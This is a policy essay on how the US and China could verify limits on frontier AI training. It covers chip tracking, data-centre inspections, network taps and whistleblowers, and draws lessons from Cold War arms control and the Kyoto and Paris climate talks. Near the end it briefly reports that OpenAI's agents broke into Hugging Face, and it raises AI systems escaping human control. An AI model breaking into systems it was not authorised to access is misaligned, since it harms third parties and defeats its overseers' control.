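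Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop smuggling by requiring companies to secure exported AI chips with a ping system, on-site audits or another approved method. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

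*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It recommends pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It judges the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. A March version of the bill gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's audits are only "periodic", when inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice. A treaty would also have to cover chips inside the United States, which the bill does not cover.

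New chips are much easier to account for than those already in use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Even the low estimate is nearly enough for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, if someone could gather all those chips. Worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

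The untracked chips will matter less as the total grows. The world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If governments registered every new chip from today and that rate continued, today's chips would provide only about 9% of the total in two years. More recent figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) suggest a doubling time closer to nine months, which would raise that share to 16%. Each year that governments delay registration adds more untracked chips than the year before.

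Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, and countries already use them to watch each other's weapons. A site that draws more than 10 megawatts needs large cooling equipment that would look out of place on most buildings of the same size. In one test, a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above that level but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also cannot rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

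Electricity records can help identify a data centre, because its demand hardly varies between day and night. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Even if the number has since doubled, inspectors could visit all of them.

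Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, look for tampering and install cameras. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI compares these visits to inspections under START, the American and Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and thinks they could begin quickly once governments agreed. The visits would reveal a site's layout and equipment, so a country would be much more reluctant to open a data centre that its army or spies used. Governments would also need the right to demand visits to undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members such a right, but none has ever used it.

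### Seeing what the chips are doing

A 300-megawatt data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering millions of customers' questions. An inspector who could read everything on its computers could tell the difference, but could also steal the model. Most technical research on verification tries to solve this problem.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed one of the first detailed ways to check compliance. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. An inspector could later check that the recorded run would have produced those snapshots. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

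Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has 2 million registered chips and secretly uses 300,000 of them, or 15%, for a banned run. If inspectors choose 30 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip involved is 0.85³⁰, or less than 1%. For a run on 32,000 chips, they would need to check about 285 to be equally sure. These odds apply only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and the chips save accurate snapshots.

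Harack and colleagues describe a way to check the records without showing them to anyone:

1. Equipment in the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from the data and programs it handles. The code reveals nothing about them, but the owner cannot change them later without producing a mismatch.
2. The owner sends the original data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
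3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code and run tests that both sides have agreed on.
4. The inspectors learn only whether the work followed the rules.

The codes could come from the AI chips or from separate devices. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features that could produce the codes. Adding new features would take several years because companies would have to design new chips and then replace much of the existing stock. A country also cannot fully examine a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so China would have to trust that an American chip contained nothing hidden.

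Separate devices avoid much of this problem, because they can be simple enough for both countries to inspect or build together. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a power meter shows how heavily the chips are being used. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that a focused effort could produce such devices in as little as several months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors would then have evidence of what the computers had done, even if they did not trust the chips.

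*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) proposes a system for existing data centres that combines network taps with recomputation, in which inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether they get the declared result. Each country would supply computers it trusts, and the two would compare results. This could avoid the need for a jointly guarded data centre, but confidential data would have to pass through computers the rival supplied.

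Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its pilot, which attaches network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips and recomputes their work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. But a rack holds at most a few dozen chips, while a frontier training run uses hundreds of thousands.

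### Asking the people who know

A secret project needs skilled staff, and some of them may reveal it. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors could interview them, as they can interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also pay for information. America's financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

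Governments could introduce these methods soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues warn that the methods' effectiveness is unclear, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would risk prison, and an American engineer might too. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews could also expose more secrets than a power meter, so governments would want to limit the questions.

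Interviewing staff may become a less effective check if AI takes over most AI research, because a secret project would need fewer people for inspectors to question. However, inspectors could monitor the AI systems doing the research much more closely than human researchers without raising the same objections about privacy.

### When could all this be ready?

Recent studies agree that countries could check some promises now, but not the detailed use of a data centre. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) said that methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing, but gave no date. Chinese and Western researchers wrote it together, so it is useful evidence that experts on both sides take the problem seriously. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for cryptographic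 proofs that keep a model's weights secret.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress found that none of the main technologies was mature and estimated that barely 50 people in the world were working on technical verification. If governments wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. The institute proposed that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to pay for prototypes, competitions and a data centre that outsiders could fully check.

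In June, Scher reviewed 28 ways to check limits on AI research and was unsure how easy checking would be. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies seemed best for finding secret projects, and automated code reviews seemed best for monitoring known companies. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that governments could already monitor power use, study trade data and inspect sites. Proofs of what a company had trained and meters built into chips would matter more to a treaty, but both were still at the research stage.

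Researchers writing in 2025 were somewhat more hopeful. Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the technologies had yet to be built or thoroughly tested. Harack and colleagues concluded that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but would be able to after five years of serious effort.

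Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, called for research on tamper-proof devices that protect secrets. Two years later, such devices are still the main thing missing. Many of these researchers want AI agreements to succeed, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

Harack and colleagues count their five years from when governments begin a serious effort, and 50 people do not amount to one. At the present pace, a complete system is unlikely before the early 2030s. A well-funded programme could perhaps have network taps and recomputation working at a few large sites in a year or two. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for building prototypes would cost tens of millions of dollars, which is tiny compared with what large technology companies spend on AI. Paying for this research would not delay any American model, so people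 who say they would accept verifiable limits should be among its strongest supporters.

### Why might the checks fail?

Sceptics have good reason to doubt that even a well-designed system would work for long, partly because a fixed limit on computation goes out of date. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with a third of the computation, a limit of 10²⁶ operations will permit what used to take 3 × 10²⁶. Negotiators could lower the limit each time, but eventually it would be too low for satellites to help. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of a treaty to fail. Monitoring chips in known places would still be possible, but it would cost more.

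Developers might also be able to spread a training run over many smaller sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical with little loss of efficiency, and design their system to cover small data centres as well as large ones. A treaty that covered only the largest sites would be easier to evade in this way.

A ban on large training runs would slow the next generation of models, but it would also leave governments free to use existing ones for research. A model can often solve harder problems when given more computing power for each one, and thousands of copies can do research together. Scher regards secret data centres as the most difficult challenge because a capable model running in one could carry on AI research without human experts.

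Wasil and colleagues left the question of how to respond to a violation to later work, and Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection. If China caught an American company cheating, or the United States caught a Chinese one, the injured country could impose sanctions, resume its own development or threaten force. The response matters because inspections do little to deter a cheater who expects only a diplomatic complaint.

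These objections are strongest against a permanent ban on superintelligence and weaker against more modest promises. A two-year treaty would not have to withstand ten years of better algorithms, and an exchange of safety-test results does not depend on finding every chip.

### How good do the checks have to be?

Verification does not have to catch every violation, only those that could matter, and early enough for the other country to respond. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by this standard. In terms of breakout time, an agreement is safe enough if:

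time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The figures above give a rough estimate of breakout time for a limit on training. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs about 27 million chip-days, or 302,000 chips for 90 days. If a government hid 100,000 chips, the run would take about nine months, and with 10,000 it would take more than seven years.

But if both countries had stopped at the level of GPT-6 Astra, copying it would give the cheater no advantage over America. Suppose an advantage required ten times as much computation. That would take seven and a half years on 100,000 hidden chips, or two and a half if better algorithms cut the required computation to a third. Inspectors who found the site within a year would find it before the cheater gained that advantage.

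This is reassuring as long as progress depends on large training runs. If a secret data centre could improve its AI quickly by having existing models do the research, the breakout time might be only a few months, and nobody knows how to estimate it well. It would therefore be safer to agree on limits before AI can do most AI research.

A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using all its chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. In theory, it could use them to complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in two weeks, but in practice it would take much longer because the chips are in many different places and developers need time to prepare. If the United States responded, it could do the same work about seven times as fast, because about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone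 to the United States and 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

The United States can therefore accept weaker checks than China can. It has more chips and a lead of about eight months, which a Chinese project would have to make up before it could pull ahead. Even a small American violation could put China much further behind. China would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although American politicians usually talk about verification as something that China would have to accept.

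Those inspections could reduce America's lead, because a badly designed monitoring device might let Chinese spies copy a model's weights. Americans who worry about falling behind therefore have as good a reason to want secure checks as to reject hurried, intrusive ones.

Several imperfect checks can be quite effective together. Suppose that each of Baker and colleagues' six layers has a 30% chance of exposing a violation within a year. If the layers are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. With only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence, which governments could use soonest, it is 66%. The true figure could be lower, because a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both interviews and whistleblower programmes. Still, a two-in-three chance of exposure would deter a government that had a lot to lose from being caught.

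Good verification may also give China a reason to sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that if America could confirm how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some export bans with supervised sales. China would get more computing power, though large sales could still shrink America's lead.

No calculation can settle how much inspection the two governments would tolerate. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban could be expressed as a single number.

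## What happened when states would not hold back until their rivals did?

American officials have faced versions of the falling-behind argument since 1949. In three Cold War cases they went ahead with weapons programs without making an offer the Soviet Union was likely to accept. In two of those cases the Soviet Union built the same weapons within a few years, and in the third it built a bigger force of them within about a decade. In 1979 the United States and its allies announced new missiles for Europe but offered to negotiate before deploying them, and eight years later the two superpowers agreed to scrap every missile of that type. The closest match to today's argument comes from climate policy, where in 1997 the Senate opposed any limits on emissions that did not also bind countries such as China.

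### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, much sooner than many Americans had expected. Some scientists and officials in Washington wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called a crash programme "the way to stay ahead".

The commission consulted its scientific advisers, whose chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concentrated effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise:

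- Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the bomb. They argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, that the United States could answer a Soviet super with its many atomic bombs, and that American restraint would set an example.
- Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from a distance, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

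The majority favoured unilateral restraint, while the minority favoured a commitment that the committee's report describes as conditional on the Soviet response.

Secretary of State Dean Acheson listened to Oppenheimer at length but was not persuaded. "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" he asked, according to his aide Gordon Arneson in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. The exact wording is uncertain because Arneson was recalling the conversation decades later and told the story twice in the interview, in slightly different words.

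It is a strong objection to the majority's position, because Oppenheimer and his colleagues never gave a solid reason to think Stalin would follow an American example. But it does not count against Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a conditional pledge, under which the United States could have gone ahead as soon as the Soviet Union refused. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that there was no evidence Acheson had ever studied their proposal.

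President Harry Truman did not hear of it before he decided, either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not prevent one. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his three main advisers on the matter for seven minutes and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They said yes, and he told them to go ahead without asking whether the Russians might agree not to build the weapon. The historian Barton Bernstein argued in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that Truman's own inclinations had already made the decision "virtually inevitable".

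Truman was right to think that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Evidence that emerged after Bundy wrote shows that Soviet physicists, including Andrei Sakharov, had been working on a design since 1948. In February 1950, less than a month after Truman announced his decision, the Soviet government ordered them to build it. The research came before the American decision, though the announcement may have sped it up. The United States tested first, in November 1952. The Soviet Union exploded a much smaller and less advanced device in August 1953, and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

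Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time. Herbert York, a physicist and former director of an American weapons laboratory, disagreed. After comparing the two countries' tests, he concluded that the United States could have waited until the Soviet test of 1953 to start work and still built an equivalent weapon in time, with its atomic bombs as protection. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged the committee basically correct. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought that any president who held back alone would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to pull ahead.

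Bundy thought the government had missed the better option of proposing that neither country test a hydrogen bomb. Nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test without any inspectors. American scientists could also have continued their theoretical work in case the Soviet Union broke the agreement. But the ban had to come before the first test. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American science during the war, urged Acheson in 1952 to postpone the test for this reason, but by then it was too late.

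Stalin might well have refused. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, which supports Acheson's objection. Bundy claimed only that nobody tried to find out whether Stalin would agree. A refusal would have done the United States little harm, since it could have kept working on the bomb while it waited for an answer.

### The missile gap

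In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on a rocket designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile. That December, American intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis (CIA, 1975). A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described several possible Soviet programmes. Under one of the faster ones, Soviet planners could be highly confident by mid-1961 of severely damaging most American bomber bases in a first salvo.

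The press went further, reporting that the Soviet Union had hundreds of ICBM launchers ready while the United States had none, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence official's memoir. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a major issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In January 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower made the one attempt at a mutual limit, proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing missiles that travelled through outer space. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its foreign bases in return, and the two sides reached no agreement. After that, American politicians argued mostly about how fast to build missiles.

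During the supposed missile gap of the Cold War, the United States overestimated Soviet missile strength. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, and a 1961 American *National Intelligence Estimate* noted that propaganda had built up "an image of great ICBM strength" when most of the Soviet ability to strike America lay in bombers and submarines. An official memo from September 1961, published by the Office of the Historian, gave estimates ranging from "a few" launchers to 125 and called the government's figure of 50 to 100 "probably too high". Later that month, the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961) reported the first positive identification of Soviet launch sites and cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number at about four. The CIA's own history, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, treats the gap as a myth.

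The build-up continued after the fear had passed. Kennedy had sped up missile production soon after taking office, and the United States eventually installed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of that time, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union then built more missiles of its own, and by October 1972 it had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, roughly 450 more than the United States.

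Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals too. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter denied in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974) that the United States had systematically overestimated Soviet forces. After 1961, American analysts often predicted fewer Soviet missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. Both the overestimates and the underestimates came from poor information. American officials know much more about Chinese AI than Eisenhower knew about Soviet missiles, because they can download many of the best Chinese models and test them. But they cannot test models that Chinese companies keep to themselves, so a candidate could still campaign on the possibility of a secret Chinese lead.

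### Multiple warheads

In the 1960s the United States developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and American planners feared that it would later defend the whole country. With more warheads, the United States could overwhelm the defences.

The United States tested the new missiles in August 1968, five years before the Soviet Union tested comparable ones. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to ask the president to propose that both countries suspend the deployment of new strategic weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had already begun, and that month each government proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to reject. The American proposal banned testing and deployment but required inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet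 leaders had always refused. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment, but the United States could not see inside Soviet factories to verify a halt in production, and Soviet engineers could have used the tests it still allowed to catch up.

A ban on flight tests alone would have been easier to check, because each country could watch the other's missiles from a distance. But the United States had already done much of its testing, so Soviet leaders would have had to accept permanent inferiority. A freeze on AI training would present China with the same problem.

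American MIRVs went into service in June 1970, two months after the offers. SALT I, which the two countries signed in May 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit the warheads each missile could carry. On the same day they signed a treaty that restricted missile defences to two small sites in each country. That removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept them.

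The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, and they were larger than America's and could carry more warheads. Its 308 biggest missiles eventually carried up to ten each, or 3,080 warheads. The Soviets could aim two at each of America's 1,054 ICBM silos and still have more than 900 left. By the end of the decade, American politicians were warning that a surprise attack could destroy the country's land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had directed American policy in the arms control talks, had said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

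The Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs whatever the United States did. Still, the United States had a lead of about five years and used it to deploy MIRVs, and Soviet MIRVs later threatened American missiles. The best time to propose a ban was before the 1968 tests, when neither country had anything to give up.

### NATO's offer

From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile three-warhead missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not most of the United States. European leaders feared that Moscow could threaten them without threatening America, and that an American president might then hesitate to defend them.

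On 12 December 1979 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, decided that the United States would deploy 572 missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles. The United States would also offer to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union, and NATO would reconsider how many it needed depending on the results. The missiles would not be ready until late 1983, so the Soviet Union had four years to make a deal.

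President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option" in November 1981. The United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, thought the Soviet Union would never agree to remove missiles it had already deployed to stop the deployment of ones that did not yet exist. Some critics suspected that Pentagon officials liked the proposal for that reason.

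At first the sceptics seemed to be right. In 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, and both governments turned it down. Huge crowds in European cities protested against the American missiles. When the first ones arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Meanwhile the Soviet Union kept adding SS-20s until it had more than 400.

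Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases and keep a permanent post outside one of its missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew because Russia had deployed a missile that violated it.

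Historians dispute how much the deployment contributed to the treaty. Supporters point out that the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles only after NATO had installed some of its own, and that Soviet leaders were particularly alarmed by the Pershing IIs, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that "peace through strength" could not explain the treaty, and gave more weight to Gorbachev's new ideas about security and to the European left, which had called for zero missiles before Reagan did. The order of events fits Risse-Kappen's view fairly well, since four years of threats and sixteen months of deployment had produced no agreement before Gorbachev took over. The change of leader probably explains why the Soviet Union accepted the deal, but Gorbachev would have had less reason to sign if NATO had had no missiles to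 trade.

The strategy was also dangerous. In November 1983, Soviet officials were alarmed by a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, though historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

### The Senate's condition on climate

In 1992 most of the world's governments adopted a climate change convention that gave industrial countries the leading role in cutting emissions. Three years later they agreed to negotiate binding limits by 1997, with "no new commitments for developing countries" (Congressional Research Service, 2013), a group that included China.

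In July 1997, before negotiators met in Kyoto to finish the climate agreement, the U.S. Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. *S. Res. 98* (1997) opposed signing any agreement that set new limits for industrial countries unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". These terms are much clearer than those American politicians have given for AI, because they specify who must act, what kind of commitment is required and when it must apply.

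But the resolution also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Either objection was enough to reject the treaty, so even if China had accepted limits, a senator could still have voted against it because it cost too much.

The sponsors seem to have wanted different things. Byrd worried about American industry, but in a statement printed in the Congressional Record he also feared that the agreement would fail to address "a looming threat to the global environment". Hagel told the Senate that the need for the treaty was "questionable". Limits on China's emissions could have satisfied someone with Byrd's worries, but someone who doubted the need for any treaty would have had little reason to care about them.

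The Senate was right that an agreement without China would leave out a large and growing share of emissions. The resolution warned that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of industrial countries as early as 2015, and China passed the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Developing countries also had a good argument, because they were much poorer and industrial countries had produced about two-thirds of the world's emissions, excluding those from deforestation, at the time of the 1992 convention.

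The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries anyway. President Bill Clinton signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Supporters of the resolution regard this as a success. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Global Warming Resolution Marks 10th Anniversary* (2007) praised the Senate's "foresight and prudence", and the Heritage Foundation's *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen* argued that the United States should also stay out of any later treaty that failed the resolution's test.

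But refusing Kyoto did not bring China into an agreement. According to a summary published by Columbia Law School, Bush's administration wanted commitments from China and other large developing countries, but it ran out of time and probably lacked the credibility on climate change to draw other governments away from the Kyoto model. Holding out may have made it harder for the United States to get those commitments.

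In 2005 Senators Richard Lugar and Joe Biden tried to turn the condition into an offer, introducing a resolution that called for the United States to join negotiations on commitments by all major emitters. Claussen (2005) welcomed it on behalf of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change in *On the Lugar-Biden Climate Change Resolution*. E&E News reported that the Senate's original demand was still a "guiding star" for President Barack Obama's negotiators. A summit in Copenhagen failed in 2009, but in November 2014 Obama and Xi Jinping announced targets together. The United States would cut its emissions to at least 26% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's would stop rising by about 2030. The next year almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement, which, according to *Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, had the same core features as the document many had rejected in Copenhagen.

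Getting a Chinese commitment with a target date had taken 18 years. Whether Paris met the Senate's condition is debatable, since each country chooses its own target and none has a legal duty to reach it. But Susan Biniaz, in *What Happened to Byrd-Hagel?*, found that the resolution did not appear to play a role when Trump's administration and the Senate considered whether to stay in the agreement. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and complained that China could keep increasing its emissions for years. Biden rejoined in 2021 and Trump left again. In January 2026 Trump also announced a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, a step many had thought unnecessary, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026).

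Chinese officials who remember this history might doubt that the United States would adopt lasting limits on AI if China accepted them, even though Trump had made no promise in 1997 and so did not break one.

### Why did NATO's condition lead to a treaty?

| Case | What the United States asked for | Were there talks? | What a refusal would cost the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb | Nothing | No | No offer to refuse |
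| Missile gap | An end to missile tests in space (1958) | Not on missile numbers | Little |
| MIRVs | A ban with inspections on Soviet territory | Yes | Little that the United States had not already decided to do |
| NATO's decision | Removal of the SS-20s | Yes, with four years before deployment | 572 new missiles in Western Europe |
| Byrd–Hagel | Scheduled limits on developing countries' emissions | Yes, but under a mandate that exempted those countries | Very little |

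Unlike the others, NATO's condition had stated terms, talks that could satisfy them, and a real penalty for the Soviet Union if it refused. It is easy to see how each of these helped, but five cases are too few to prove that a condition needs all three, and even NATO's might have failed without Gorbachev.

A country that states clear terms may have to honor them if its rival accepts. If some American officials chose the zero option because they expected a refusal, they misjudged. When Gorbachev accepted zero, several Western European leaders were uneasy about losing the American missiles, but their governments had publicly supported the proposal for years and could hardly reject it. A politician who asks only that China "do the same" can't be held to the offer in this way, because it doesn't specify what China would have to do.

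Talks matter because the first offer is often unacceptable, but talks alone are not enough. When the United States and the Soviet Union made proposals on MIRVs, each government could negotiate while keeping its weapon. NATO's delay before deploying its missiles gave both sides time to bargain, and the talks could resume after the missiles arrived.

An offer can only put pressure on a rival that cares about the consequences of refusing. In 1948 the physicist Niels Bohr suggested offering the Soviet Union an open exchange of scientific information. Arneson, who went to see Bohr for the State Department, recalled in an interview for the Truman Library that Bohr saw no chance the Soviets would accept but thought refusing would disgrace them in the eyes of the world. Arneson replied that Soviet leaders did not care what the world thought.

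China would lose very little today by refusing to limit its AI. American companies are already building as fast as they can, so the United States could not threaten to speed up in response. It would have to offer or withhold something else, most obviously chips. It could promise supervised sales if China accepted limits and threaten tighter controls if China did not.

### How AI differs from missiles

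The historian Niall Ferguson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that China has more reason to negotiate now than the Soviet Union had early in the Cold War. Soviet leaders did not want to discuss limits until they had caught up. Ferguson thinks China needs talks because it is behind and could fear an American attack before it catches up. But weakness can also make a government avoid inspections. In the Truman Library interview, Arneson recalled that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later admitted to having refused inspections because they would have revealed how weak his country was. China might likewise welcome talks but refuse inspections that would expose its weakness.

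Ferguson also describes two races, one between the superpowers and one among a few companies. NATO could offer to cancel its missiles because governments had ordered them. An American president has much less control over what OpenAI or Google builds, so negotiators could promise lasting limits only if Congress gave the government the power to enforce them. Climate is a better comparison, since most emissions also come from private companies. The Byrd–Hagel resolution called for any treaty sent to the Senate to come with an explanation of the laws needed to carry it out and an analysis of the costs. An AI treaty would need the same preparation, and Congress could start on it before China agreed to anything.

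A country gives up more when it restrains a technology that has civilian uses. The General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications", so a country that gave it up would lose only a weapon. More than a billion people use AI, and a country that stopped developing it would lose better medicines and software along with any military advantage. But civilian uses also allow governments to choose milder limits, such as requiring companies to test a model before selling it, as they do with aircraft.

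The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that an AI model can harm people in the country that built it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. American nuclear weapons did little direct harm to Americans, apart from accidents and fallout from tests, so the main reason to limit them was to get the Soviet Union to limit its own. A rule that prevents accidents like the Hugging Face break-in benefits Americans even if China never adopts one.

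Climate change lies between the two. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and most of the damage from American emissions falls on other countries. So the Senate had a better reason to insist on Chinese participation in 1997 than it would have for most rules on AI testing or incident reporting. The AI danger most like climate change is the most extreme one, in which a system escapes human control and harms everyone, whichever country built it.

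## What happened when states held back first?

American presidents have sometimes held back before a rival agreed to do the same. In June 1963 John F. Kennedy promised not to be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and eight weeks later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days. But after Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union promised to do so too, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

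### Osgood's proposal

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, wanted a way to hold back first without staking everything on the rival's goodwill. His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* called it "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT:

1. A country announces a small step in advance and invites its rival to answer with a step of its own.
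2. It takes the step on the promised date, even if the rival has agreed to nothing, and in a form the rival can check.
3. If the rival answers, the next step can be riskier. If it doesn't, the country may try a few more small steps, but it does not raise the stakes.
4. Throughout, the country keeps enough weapons to defend itself and retaliate.

In Osgood's plan, a state begins with unilateral restraint, and its larger steps depend on the rival's response. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reported his reasoning to a student disarmament group that the great powers already responded to each other's moves, so the pattern that drove the arms race could also reverse it.

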